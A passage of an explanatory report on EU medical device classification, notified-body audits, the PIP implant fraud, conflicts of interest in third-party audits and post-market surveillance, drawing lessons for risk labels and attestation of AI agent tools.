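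Disputes also suggest that the rules are unclear. National authorities in nine countries reported 23 decisions under the present regulation on disagreements between makers and notified bodies about a device's class. The Commission found that the outcomes were split between the two sides. If makers had mostly been bluffing, they should have lost nearly every time. But only makers with a reasonable case are likely to take a dispute that far, and a maker who declares class I has no notified body to disagree with. Authorities also have trouble with borderline products, and their consultations with one another on these took 347 days on average.

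OpenRegulatory's *The MDR Class I Software Situation* lists more than 20 software products sold as class I under the new rules, even though official guidance suggested that hardly any software belonged in that class. One was an app for depression, although OpenRegulatory had heard that an authority considered such software at least class IIa. Another, for dizziness, later moved to class IIa, but OpenRegulatory didn't know whether an authority had objected or the maker had added features.

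Confusion and strategy can also occur together. A maker who honestly can't tell whether its app belongs in class I or IIa will probably choose the reading that saves €150,000. The pattern of makers' errors could help separate the two motives, whereas asking makers directly would reveal little. Honest mistakes should go in both directions, as the corrections to Google's privacy labels did. Mistakes made to save money should mostly lower the class, and should cluster at the boundary between classes I and IIa, where outside review begins. A maker has less to gain at the boundary between IIa and IIb, because it needs a notified body either way. An authority could reclassify a random sample of devices and compare the errors at the two boundaries.

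Tools allow a similar comparison within a single label. A false read-only hint can remove a prompt, while no client that Nuri checked acted on the idempotent hint by default. Carelessness alone should produce errors in both hints, in no particular direction. If errors in the read-only hint lean heavily towards "safe" and errors in the idempotent hint do not, makers are probably trying to avoid the prompt. The comparison would be imperfect because programmers may find one definition harder to apply than the other.

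No published study has made either comparison, so it is unknown what share of misclassification is deliberate for either devices or tools. The size of the gains suggests that the share is higher for devices. A medical software firm can save more than a year's profit by choosing class I, while most makers of free tools gain so little from a false hint that carelessness is more likely to explain it.

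## How notified bodies check products, and where they have failed

A device maker that declares class IIa or higher must let a notified body examine its work before sale. The body mostly examines documents and how the company is run, and it tests the product itself less often than many buyers assume. These checks can catch a careless maker, but a French breast implant maker deceived its auditors for about nine years by showing them records of a product it had largely stopped making.

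### From designation to certificate

An organisation that wants to become a notified body applies to an authority in its own EU country, which examines its independence, staff and procedures. A joint assessment team, normally three experts from the Commission and other member states, joins the authority's visit to the organisation and gives its own opinion. If the country designates the organisation, it lists the kinds of device the organisation may assess, so a body with expertise only in wheelchairs can't certify pacemakers.

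A maker may apply to only one body at a time for the same assessment. It has to disclose any earlier application that it withdrew or that another body refused, which makes it harder to hide a rejection from the next body.

The notified body first checks whether the product is a medical device and whether the declared class is right. If it considers the class too low, it explains why, and the maker can amend the application. If the maker refuses, the dispute goes to the national authority. The body can't impose the higher class itself, but it doesn't certify the product while the dispute is open.

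Auditors then visit the company. They interview staff and trace a few cases through the records to check whether the company follows its own procedures when it changes a design, picks a supplier or receives a complaint. Other reviewers read the technical documentation, which contains the design, the risk analysis, the test reports and the clinical evaluation. The company ran or commissioned most of the tests, and the notified body can demand more if the results don't convince it.

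How much of the documentation the body reads depends on the class.

| Class | Technical files the body reads before it certifies |
|---|---|
| IIa | At least one device from each category |
| IIb | At least one device from each generic group, meaning devices with a similar purpose or technology; every device for most implants |
| III | Every device |

A company with twelve class IIa products in three categories could get its certificate after the notified body had read three files, one from each category. The body reads more of the files in later years, following a sampling plan. If all twelve products were in class III, the body would have to read all twelve files before issuing the certificate. For class III implants, it must also send its assessment of the clinical evidence to a panel of independent experts, who may comment on it.

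A certificate lasts at most five years, and the maker can then apply to renew it. While it is valid, the notified body audits the maker at least once a year. At least once every five years, the body must also visit unannounced and test a sample of current production against the approved file. For class III devices, the auditors also check the essential materials and, where appropriate, whether the quantities bought match the number of devices finished. The check on quantities addresses a particular fraud.

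### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a company in the south of France founded by Jean-Claude Mas in 1991, sold silicone breast implants around the world. In 1997 it hired TÜV Rheinland, a German testing organisation, as its notified body. TÜV Rheinland certified PIP's quality system and, after the EU moved breast implants from class IIb to class III in 2003, also examined the design file. The file specified a medical-grade silicone gel from an American supplier, NuSil.

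According to the French authorities, from 2001 PIP filled most of its implants with its own gel, made from cheaper industrial silicone that nobody had approved for use in the body. Press reports put the cost of this gel at about €5 a litre, against €35 for the approved NuSil gel. PIP kept buying some NuSil gel, so it had genuine invoices and drums to show visitors.

TÜV Rheinland made eight visits between 1998 and 2008 and announced all of them in advance. Once PIP was using industrial silicone, staff removed the drums of it before each visit and adjusted the records. Mas later told the police that he had ordered staff to hide the truth from the auditors. In those ten years TÜV Rheinland never had an implant tested and never inspected PIP's business records, which would have shown how little approved gel the company bought for the number of implants it sold.

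Surgeons uncovered the problem by reporting an unusual number of ruptures. In March 2010 inspectors from the French medicines agency visited the factory, found the unapproved silicone and stopped sales. PIP went into liquidation the same month. An estimated 300,000 to 400,000 women had its implants. An expert group for the National Health Service in England concluded in 2012 that PIP implants were two to six times as likely to rupture as other brands, but found no sign that the gel caused cancer. A court in Marseille convicted Mas of aggravated fraud in 2013 and sentenced him to four years in prison.

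From 2003, PIP's implants were in the highest risk class, so the company had not declared too low a class. They received the most thorough review the law provided. The review failed because it only checked whether PIP's documentation met the legal requirements, and nobody independent checked that the implants matched the documentation.

There was at least one public warning. The FDA inspected PIP in 2000 over its saline implants, which contain salt water, and sent the company a letter listing serious faults in its quality system. The letter did not concern the gel, but FDA inspectors had found problems at a company that TÜV Rheinland considered well run.

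A tool maker that runs its own server could easily copy this fraud. It could give a directory's reviewers an honest version of the refund tool and give shops a different one, since a hosted server can often recognise a test account. Reviewers would not discover the substitution by reading the submitted code. The equivalent of counting the drums would be to compare what the tool reports with the payment provider's ledger, which the maker doesn't control.

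### Court rulings on the notified body's duties

PIP had gone bankrupt, so women sued TÜV Rheinland. It replied that PIP had deceived it too, and that it had done all the law required.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who received PIP implants in 2008 and later had them removed, sued for €40,000. Germany's Federal Court of Justice referred her case to the Court of Justice of the EU, which ruled in February 2017. The EU court held that, under the old directive, a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine a maker's business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to find out. The court also held that notified bodies exist to protect the people who end up with the device. Whether a patient can claim damages from a negligent body depends on national law.

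Schmitt lost in June 2017, when the German court found nothing in her case to show that TÜV Rheinland had had such evidence before her operation. But in February 2020, in a case brought by a health insurer, the same court held that the German rules on notified bodies protect patients, so a body that breaks them can owe damages. It sent the case back to the lower court to establish the facts.

French courts took longer to decide whether TÜV Rheinland was liable. A commercial court in Toulon held it liable in 2013 and awarded about 1,600 women €3,000 each as a first payment. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed this in 2015, finding that the notified body had met its obligations. France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, overturned that ruling in October 2018 and sent the case to Paris. In May 2021 the Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent, in a case that involved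 some 2,700 women.

The German and French courts applied the same EU rule and reached different results, mainly because the rule depends on what counts as evidence. A body that checks very little will seldom find a reason to check further. Under the Schmitt ruling, an auditor who never asked for the purchase ledger could truthfully say he had seen no cause for concern in it. The French judges were more willing to ask what a careful auditor would have noticed.

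### A fake hip and a fruit net

Journalists twice tested how notified bodies treat a maker whose file openly describes a bad product. The PIP case does not show this, because PIP lied to its auditors.

In 2012 reporters from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* posed as representatives of an invented Chinese company that wanted to sell an all-metal hip implant. They based the design on the ASR, a hip that DePuy had recalled in 2010 because too many patients needed a second operation. Their file contained data suggesting that the implant, like the ASR, would shed metal into the body. A notified body in central Europe was still willing to approve it.

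The Dutch television journalist Jet Schouten went further by presenting a net for packaging mandarin oranges, with a supporting file, as a mesh for a woman's pelvic organs. The notified bodies that considered it raised no fundamental objection. She ran the test a few years before 2018, when the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists made it famous in the *Implant Files*, a series on badly regulated devices.

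Neither product received a final certificate. To get one, the reporters would have needed a factory for the auditors to visit, and a sceptical auditor might have stopped the project at that stage. The tests also can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because the notified bodies weren't chosen at random. But a maker can choose which body to ask, so it needs only one lenient body to gain access to the whole EU market.

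The fruit net would face a stricter procedure now, because the MDR puts surgical meshes in class III and a notified body has to read the file for each one. A longer file would not necessarily have hindered Schouten, whose product was a fairly ordinary mesh on paper. A reviewer with a physical sample would have been more likely to notice that it was a fruit net.

### Stricter designation and the queues that followed

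The Commission and national governments tightened supervision soon after the PIP scandal. From 2013, joint teams of national and Commission experts assessed notified bodies, which had previously answered mainly to the authorities of their own country. In September 2013 the Commission also recommended that notified bodies visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every three years and check samples and purchases of materials. The number of notified bodies for medical devices fell from about 80 in 2012 to fewer than 60 by the end of the decade, as some gave up the work and others lost their designation.

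Under the MDR, all the remaining bodies had to apply again. Only about 20 had been designated when the regulation took effect in May 2021, and they had to recheck products that several times as many bodies had certified under the old rules.

The backlog was soon obvious. In April 2022 makers held 22,793 valid certificates under the old directives, and about 17,000 of these were due to expire between January and May 2024. By October 2022 the newly designated bodies had received 8,120 applications and issued 1,990 certificates. The Commission estimated that at this pace they would issue about 7,000 by May 2024, less than a third of the certificates that needed replacing. The Commission proposed a longer transition in January 2023, and the EU adopted it within weeks.

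The EU had too few approved assessors to carry out its new checks, so it kept products on sale under the old ones, which it had just judged inadequate. Some of those products can stay on the market until the end of 2028. BEUC's *Revision of the EU medical devices regulations* (2026), a paper from Europe's main consumer federation, argues that these extensions have kept consumers from getting the full benefit of the new rules.

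By December 2025, the number of notified bodies under the MDR had grown to 51, according to the European Commission. Certification was still slow, and most notified bodies in the Austrian survey typically needed more than a year to issue both certificates. According to the Commission's evaluation, the problems make one another worse. Slow designation limits the number of assessors, uneven supervision lets them interpret the rules differently, and incomplete clinical evidence from manufacturers makes each assessment longer.

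A directory that had outsiders certify tools would run into the same shortage of assessors much sooner. If assessors could check 2,000 tools a year and the directory required certificates for 20,000 from a fixed date, it would have to remove most of them or keep postponing the date. Starting with the tools that can make payments or delete data would avoid this, as long as the assessors could identify those tools without relying on the labels they were checking.

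### Devices approved first in Europe

Before the MDR, makers could usually sell a new high-risk device in Europe earlier than in the United States, where the FDA reviews the evidence itself and generally asked for more of it. Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues used this difference to compare the two systems in *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes* (2016). They identified new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices that received CE marking between 2005 and 2010, then searched for later safety alerts and recalls.

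Of 309 devices, 206 were approved in both the EU and the US, and 63% of those 206 were approved first in the EU, according to Fierce Biotech's *Devices first approved in EU more likely to encounter safety issues*. Of the 232 devices approved first in the EU, 62 (27%) later had an alert or recall, compared with 11 of the 77 (14%) approved first in the US. After adjusting for differences between the devices and their time on the market, Hwang and colleagues estimated that the risk for the EU-first group was 2.9 times that for the US-first group (95% interval 1.4 to 6.2).

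About 129 of the 232 EU-first devices later reached the American market, while the other 103 never did. Some of those 103 may have failed in Europe before their makers applied to the FDA, and the FDA may have turned others away. If the 129 had alerts at the same 14% rate as the US-first devices, they would account for about 18 of the 62 alerts, leaving 44 for the 103 Europe-only devices, a rate of 43%. That rate is rather high for the Europe-only devices to explain the whole gap, but they could well explain part of it. They would still count against the European system, because it let them onto the market.

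The makers also chose where to apply first. A small company with an unproven device and little money for trials had good reason to start in Europe, so the EU-first group may have been riskier before any review. In the journal's press release, carried by Medical Xpress as *Medical device regulation in the EU and US needs urgent reform* (2016), the researchers linked the extra risk to products "introduced earlier in their development cycle". An early version of a device is likely to need more corrections, whoever approves it.

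Alerts are also an imperfect measure of harm. A recall may concern a misprinted label, and a regulator that watches the market closely will issue more alerts about equally safe devices. The number of alerts also depends on how many patients receive a device. In *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts*, one of the researchers told TCTMD, a news site for heart specialists, that European doctors seemed to be "understandably and justifiably waiting" for American trial results before they recommended new implants. If so, fewer Europeans received the new devices in the first years, and the study may understate how often those devices would have caused problems in wide use.

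The two systems differed in the evidence they required as well as in who did the checking, so the comparison doesn't show that private assessors were at fault, though it is sometimes read that way. For the riskiest devices, the FDA required evidence that a device was safe and effective, whereas the directive required evidence that it was safe and performed as its maker intended. A notified body that applied the American standard might have rejected the same products. The study also can't be used to judge self-declaration, because devices in both systems went through outside review. It best supports the conclusion that a demanding standard of evidence before sale is associated with fewer problems afterwards.

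### The proposal to drop expiry dates and surprise visits

The reform the Commission proposed in December 2025 would rewrite Rule 11 and loosen several of the checks that the EU added or strengthened after PIP.

| | Law in force | Commission's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate | Expires after at most five years | No general expiry; periodic reviews in proportion to the risk |
| Regular audit of the maker | At least once a year | Every two years where the absence of safety issues justifies it; remote audits possible |
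| Unannounced audit | At least once every five years | Only "for-cause" |
| Files for classes IIa and IIb | Samples by category or group, with more samples later | One representative device for a group, a category or the maker's entire portfolio; no routine sampling later |
| Supervision of notified bodies | Full reassessment every five years | No full reassessment; joint teams take part in monitoring at least every two years |

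A company with twelve class IIa products might then get its certificate after the notified body had read one file instead of three. The body might never read the other eleven files unless something went wrong.

The European Commission's *Cost-savings* (2025), a staff paper published with the proposal, argues that the present system treats all makers alike, whatever their risk or record. Renewals arrive in waves and take up reviewers who could be assessing new devices. The paper also argues that unannounced audits on a fixed schedule add little when a company consistently follows the rules. The European Parliament's *Simplifying and reducing the burden of the rules on medical devices* (2025) gives expected savings of €3.3 billion a year for the whole package, not only for changes to certificates and audits.

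Manufacturers agree. In May, MedTech Europe (2026) called the five-year renewal "an artificial bottleneck" and supported replacing it with periodic reviews. In a June paper, MedTech Europe (2026) said that less routine paperwork would let notified bodies and authorities concentrate on devices that raise concerns. This is a serious argument after the queues of the last five years, because an assessor who didn't have to spend a week rereading the file of a bandage with a clean record could spend that week on a new heart valve.

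BEUC accepts part of the proposal. It would let a certificate become valid indefinitely after the maker has passed one reassessment, but it wants the first certificate to expire within five years. It objects that the proposal leaves the frequency and content of the periodic reviews unclear, and it wants auditors to be allowed to visit unannounced without cause. BioMed Alliance (2026), which represents 34 European medical societies, agrees that the present rules have raised costs and reduced the supply of essential devices, but warns against simplifying them at the expense of patient care. The European Patients' Forum (EPF) asks that simplification not weaken the surveillance of products already on sale.

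The TÜV-Verband, whose members would lose work under the proposal, suggests reducing scrutiny and fees for makers that demonstrate high quality and safety, instead of lowering the requirements for everyone. This is closer to the Commission's reasoning than the association's criticism might suggest. Both would have difficulty telling which makers deserve lighter treatment. PIP would have qualified for most of the twelve years it was certified, because its record consisted largely of what it had chosen to show its auditors.

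Expiry dates and surprise visits protect patients against different things, and expiry dates are easier to give up. At renewal, the notified body mostly rereads the documents. Certificates under the old directive also lasted no more than five years, so PIP went through renewals without anyone noticing the unapproved gel. A periodic review of complaints and ruptures could be more useful, if the law fixed how often it happened.

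Unannounced audits are the only routine check that could have exposed the fraud at PIP before its implants ruptured. A rule that allows these audits only for cause is close to the duty in the Schmitt ruling, which requires a notified body to investigate once it has evidence of a problem. If a fraud is well hidden, that evidence may not appear until patients have been hurt.

Notified bodies could combine targeted and random visits as a compromise between visiting every factory on a fixed schedule and making no random visits. Suppose they can carry out 200 unannounced audits a year among 1,000 factories, enough to visit each one every five years. They could spend 150 on factories with complaints or odd purchasing records and draw the other 50 at random from all 1,000. A factory that raised no suspicion would face a 5% chance of a random visit each year, or about 37% over nine years, roughly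 the length of PIP's fraud. That is much weaker than a guaranteed visit every five years, but a maker could no longer count on a warning. The random visits would also show how many problems the targeted visits had missed.

None of these changes applies yet. Until Parliament and the Council adopt a common text, certificates still expire after five years at most, and auditors must make at least one unannounced visit in that time.

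## Who chooses and pays the assessor

A device maker chooses and pays its notified body, and commercial certifiers of other products usually work the same way. Suppose an assessor has 100 regular customers who each pay €1,000 a year for a certificate. If it fails 20 of them and they all move to a more lenient rival, it loses €20,000 a year. Even without a bribe, it may give regular customers the benefit of the doubt in close cases to avoid such losses.

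Credit ratings show signs of the same pressure. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of ratings given to the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the rated companies and the other by investors. The gap between the ratings was wider where the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

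### Reputation and liability

An assessor that passes bad products should eventually lose its reputation, and its certificates should then lose their value, but only if people find out. A shop that relies on a tool falsely labelled read-only notices nothing until a refund goes missing, and it may then blame the agent. The maker also hires the assessor, and a maker with something to hide wants one known for leniency, while users want one known for accuracy.

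Reputation still gives assessors some reason to be accurate. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more, even in a market where most people distrusted the audits. They expect better work where a few large assessors dominate, but conclude from recent American history that this isn't enough without regulatory oversight.

Liability makes an assessor pay for the harm its mistakes cause, but it works slowly. More than a decade passed between the discovery of PIP's fraud and the Paris ruling that its notified body had been negligent. Liability also depends on victims having lost enough to make suing worthwhile. If a carelessly issued certificate costs 1,000 shops €400 each, hardly any of them will hire a lawyer, although together they have lost €400,000. Heavy liability could also make certifiers so cautious that they refuse to certify any tool that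 moves money.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered certain highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. The plants hired and paid the auditors, who were supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollution. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the state's pollution control board could strike it off for a false report. Despite these rules, auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common type.

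Duflo and colleagues worked with the board to test a different arrangement at 473 plants around the state's two largest cities in 2009 and 2010. They randomly selected about half of the plants and randomly assigned an auditor to each. A central pool paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the cost of the work and a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges re-checked a random fifth of the readings without warning, measuring the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the re-checks. The least accurate quarter earned 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half earned 52,500.

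The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the experiment, the colleges re-checked a sample of these plants too, without warning the auditors.

| | Plant hires and pays the auditor | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' dust readings just below the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
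| Re-checkers' dust readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |

Auditors hired by the plants reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the dust limit, but the re-checks found that 59% did. Most of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, but the remaining cluster of readings just below the limit shows that some false reports continued.

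Of the 34 audit firms active in 2010, 15 worked under both sets of rules. These firms reported higher pollution at the plants they had not chosen, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. On average, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the research network behind the experiment, describes this as a 28% cut in air and water pollution, but the journal article reports a statistically significant reduction only in water pollution.

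The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. Those plants also faced the greatest risk of punishment. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where it polluted less than 1.5 times the limit. Accurate reports changed what plants did only where the board was likely to act on them. Likewise, an accurate label on the refund tool does not help a shop whose client ignores it.

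About three in ten plants submitted no audit in a given year, and the new rules did not significantly change that. Tool makers could avoid a directory's assessors just as easily by offering their servers elsewhere.

### Which part did the work, and whether it lasted

Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Auditors could have pocketed the extra money if higher pay had been the only change. If re-checks had been the only change, plants would still have hired the auditors, who would still have benefited from a reputation for leniency. Random assignment alone would not have helped if the fee was too low to cover the measurements.

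The evidence on two of the parts, the accuracy bonus and the re-checks, is weaker. When the bonus began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported under the new rules rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. The timing is consistent with an effect of the bonus, but something else may have changed at the same time. Auditors also became more accurate at plants under the old rules after a re-check at one of them, presumably because they realised it could happen again.

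Evidence from Italy suggests that random assignment matters a good deal. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, studied a reform that replaced town auditors chosen by mayors with auditors drawn at random. Towns' budget surpluses and debt repayments improved and stayed better, with the largest gains where mayors had been most likely to influence their auditors. The gains were also larger where the auditors had more expertise. A random draw of tool assessors should therefore include only qualified ones, so that somebody who understands payment systems tests the refund tool.

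The Gujarat experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warned that re-checkers might eventually start colluding with auditors. The state kept part of the package. The board introduced random assignment and fixed fees in January 2015, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), published by 3ie, which funded the evaluation. J-PAL says software makes the assignments so that neither auditors nor officials can influence them. But by 2019 the board had not introduced on-site re-checks, and its officials were reviewing the audit reports themselves. 3ie gives no later figures for false reports. The reports have probably become somewhat less accurate since the experiment, because a plant can still secretly pay an auditor it did not choose, and a re-check is the best way to expose the deal.

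Two other Indian states held consultations on the scheme but did not adopt it. In 2025 the national government issued its own rules for environmental auditors. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that auditors will be assigned at random. Mongabay-India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) adds that companies can also hire auditors to check their own compliance, and that the rules leave fees to later guidelines.

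### Website seals and adverse selection

TRUSTe and BBBOnLine charged website operators for privacy seals, which they displayed to reassure visitors. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared sites with and without a seal among about half a million of the most popular sites. The data came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited sites automatically. The software entered a new email address in each form it found, counted the messages that arrived, and installed downloads on a virtual computer to look for spyware.

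| Seal | Sites with the seal | Untrustworthy sites with the seal | Untrustworthy share without the seal |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 924 | 50 (5.4%) | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 (1.0%) | 2.5% |

Sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The difference was smaller but still statistically significant among sites with forms or downloads, so the greater complexity of TRUSTe customers' sites does not fully explain it. One site with the seal passed on an email address that then received 485 messages a week.

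TRUSTe relied largely on what applicants told it about themselves. According to Edelman, it had revoked two certificates in ten years and had not required a member to change anything in response to any of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003. TRUSTe limited its liability by telling users in its terms not to rely on its certifications. Edelman proposed making such certifiers liable for negligence and publishing the complaints against their members.

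The study has some weaknesses. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, and SiteAdvisor tested for spam and spyware, which TRUSTe's privacy seal did not restrict. In a reply to an early version, TRUSTe (2006) wrote that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that all those that passed had to make changes first. Neither figure shows that the sites TRUSTe certified were better than sites that never applied.

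BBBOnLine examined applicants more thoroughly, which may explain its better result. But three bad sites are too few to rule out chance, and among sites with forms or downloads, Edelman's estimate for the BBBOnLine seal was negative too, though not statistically significant. BBBOnLine also had a backlog of applications and later closed the privacy programme to new applicants.

Edelman attributes TRUSTe's result to *adverse selection*, which occurs when an offer mostly attracts the people it suits least. Suppose a certifier sells a seal to a market of 900 careful tool makers and 100 careless ones. Most careful makers already have customers who trust them, so only 90 (10%) apply. Careless makers need the seal more, so 50 (half) apply. The certifier passes all the careful applicants and rejects ten of the careless ones.

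The seal then goes to 130 makers, of whom 40 (31%) are careless, compared with 60 (7%) of the 870 makers without it. The certifier rejected only careless applicants, yet a shop would do better to choose a tool without the seal. The seal would be a good sign only if careless makers were less likely to get it than careful ones, so the certifier would have to reject more than 40 of the 50 careless applicants.

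A compulsory check avoids this problem because careful makers have to apply too. But it doesn't remove the conflict of interest that arises when makers pay their own assessors, as Gujarat's compulsory audits showed.

### Three possible assessors of tools

A *commercial certifier* that sells its services to tool makers would be in the same position as the Gujarat auditors. Its customers could leave, and many would look for the lowest price because they offer their tools for free. A certificate that costs less than a proper test would be a warning sign. The certifier would also gain from a complicated standard that makers needed help to follow. Its main reasons to be strict would be to protect its reputation and to avoid any liability it could not disclaim.

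A *platform* that lists tools can pay for the checks out of its other business. Anthropic charges nothing to list a connector in its directory, and says that all submissions go through the same review and that it does not recommend one connector over another. Such a platform loses no fee when it rejects a tool, but it still wants a large directory, because users may prefer an agent that connects to more of the services they use. If it rejected 300 of 1,000 useful tools for bad labels, it might lose users to a rival that accepted them. On the other hand, users will probably blame the platform if a listed tool sends their money to a thief.

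A platform may also make tools that compete with the ones it reviews. If it offered its own refund tool, it would benefit from labelling a rival's tool destructive and its own read-only, because users would then see prompts only for the rival's. Anthropic's statement does not address tools that Anthropic makes itself. A motive for bias is not evidence that any platform has acted on it, but an outsider should test a platform's own tools the same way as everyone else's.

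The *organisation that deploys the agent*, such as the shop, has the best reason to want accurate labels because it loses the money when a refund goes wrong, although a manager who wants faster service may welcome a label that removes prompts. Its main problem is the cost of testing. Suppose a proper test of the refund tool costs €150, there is a 5% chance that its label is false, and a false label would cost the shop €400. The expected loss is €20, so the shop will sensibly skip the test. If 500 shops use the tool, their expected losses total €10,000, and splitting the cost of one test would cost each shop 30 cents. But once the result is public, every shop can use it without paying.

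Some losses also fall on people outside the organisation. If a tool leaks the addresses of a shop's customers, the customers suffer, and the shop may never hear about it. A deployer that checks tools only to protect its own money will do too little testing for such harms.

A directory could adapt the Gujarat rules to avoid some of these problems. It would charge every maker the same fee, pick a qualified assessor at random, pay the assessor a fixed amount and have a second assessor repeat a fifth of the tests. At €150 a test, the repeats would add an average of €30 per tool. Makers could no longer shop for a lenient assessor, but the platform would still want many tools, so it would be better for an outside body to run the draw and hold the money.

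### The market for lemons and the attester

The economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars to explain how hidden quality can ruin a market. Buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one, a "lemon", will pay only an average price. Owners of good cars then refuse to sell, so the average quality of the cars on sale drops and the price falls further.

*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) applies this argument to agents that hire other agents. The hiring agent can see that another agent advertises a skill, such as summarising contracts, but not how often it does the task correctly. If advertising is free and nobody verifies it, an unreliable agent can make the same claim as a reliable one, so agents gain nothing by investing in reliability. Errors also accumulate when agents delegate in a chain. If three agents are each right 85% of the time and their errors are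 independent, all three will be right only 61% of the time.

Mittal proves that under the model's assumptions, unverified claims can't distinguish good agents from bad ones. A credential can if it costs an honest applicant no more than the gain from being believed, and costs a dishonest applicant more than that gain. Suppose a tool's maker gains €1,000 in sales from a credential confirming its read-only label. An honest maker pays €150 for the test. If a dishonest maker can pass by spending another €300 on code that recognises the test account, it will, and the credential will be worthless. The assessor would have to make cheating cost more than €1,000 in total, for example by testing through ordinary customers' accounts at unpredictable times.

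The theory concerns claims of competence, and its prediction of collapse is probably too pessimistic for risk labels. The model assumes that whoever makes a claim always gains from being believed, but many makers of free tools gain little. Yao and colleagues found that roughly one in ten destructive tools was mislabeled, which is far from universal lying. Mittal's simulation shows the predicted collapse, but Mittal chose the agents' reliability in advance and acknowledges that the results are not evidence about real systems.

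Mittal's proposals for checking the attester, the party that signs a statement about an agent, are more useful here. An attester should publish what others need to repeat the test, including the test set, the random seed and a signed record of the results. For the shop's order lookup, the statement might specify the version tested, the 1,000 orders requested and the contents of the database before and after. A rival certifier or a suspicious shop could run the same test and catch an attester that had invented its results. These repeat tests would work much like the re-checks in Gujarat but would be more precise, because a factory's pollution can change within days, while a fixed version of a program can be run again under nearly the same conditions.

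The caller can also set its own challenges, using tasks whose answers it already knows. The shop could look up a dummy order and then check whether anything in its records had changed. It would learn something about the tool without trusting any attester, though at greater cost. Mittal therefore treats attestation as a way for callers to share the expense of testing, and suggests that they compare several attesters' statements with their own experience. Attesters could also post a bond and lose it to a harmed caller if a repeat test showed that they had inflated a result.

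Attesters would publish their statements in a log that allows additions but no deletions. The precedent is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify secure websites. The logs let outsiders find bad certificates, but don't stop issuers from granting them.

Mittal admits several limits. A maker and an attester can still profit from colluding until callers have seen enough bad results. Somebody has to pay to repeat the tests. A log can expose invented results but not a biased choice of tests. For example, an attester could honestly report that 1,000 lookups of existing orders changed nothing, but never look up a missing order, which would make the tool create a record. A maker with a bad history can return under another name. Some abilities are hard to retest because the outputs vary or the test set is private, so callers have to take the attester's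 word.

Mittal would give each statement an expiry date and cancel it when the maker reports a new version, but a maker could update its server without reporting the change.

Someone also has to read the records an assessor publishes. TRUSTe published lists of the complaints it received, but according to Edelman it stopped updating them in June 2004 and resumed only in spring 2006, after a draft of the study had begun to circulate.

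## Surveillance after a product is on the market

Even an honest and competent assessor can miss faults, because the assessment takes place before most customers have used the product. A rare fault may appear only after thousands of uses, and the maker may change the product soon after the assessment. EU device law therefore requires makers to keep monitoring their products after sale and authorities to keep supervising the makers.

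### What a device maker owes after the sale

The surveillance chapter of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), the MDR, applies to every medical device, including class I devices that no notified body has reviewed. The maker must write a surveillance plan, collect data on the device's safety and performance throughout its lifetime, and use the data to update the device's risk analysis and instructions.

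The maker must also tell the authorities about any serious incident that its device caused or could reasonably have caused. The deadline runs from the day the maker learns of the incident.

| Event | Latest time to report |
|---|---|
| Serious threat to public health | 2 days |
| Death, or an unexpected serious deterioration in someone's health | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

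A maker who isn't sure whether an incident counts has to report it anyway, and can send an incomplete report first. The maker must also report lesser problems if they become significantly more frequent or severe than its file predicted and could put patients at unacceptable risk. Suppose the app that calculates doses of a blood thinner used to freeze for one user in 1,000 each month, and after an update it freezes for five in 1,000. No single freeze is serious, but the maker may have to report the increase.

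Makers of devices above class I also write periodic safety reports, at least every two years for class IIa and every year for classes IIb and III. These include sales figures, which matter because ten ruptures among 500 implants are far more alarming than ten among 500,000. A notified body must review each report on a class III device or an implant. For a class I device, the maker writes a simpler report, updates it when necessary and shows it to an authority on request. A maker that wrongly declares its device class I therefore avoids most routine scrutiny after sale as well as the review before it.

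After a serious incident, the maker must investigate, and it must tell the authority before altering the device in a way that could hide the cause. If it corrects or recalls devices, it must send users a notice that identifies those devices and explains the danger "without understating the level of risk".

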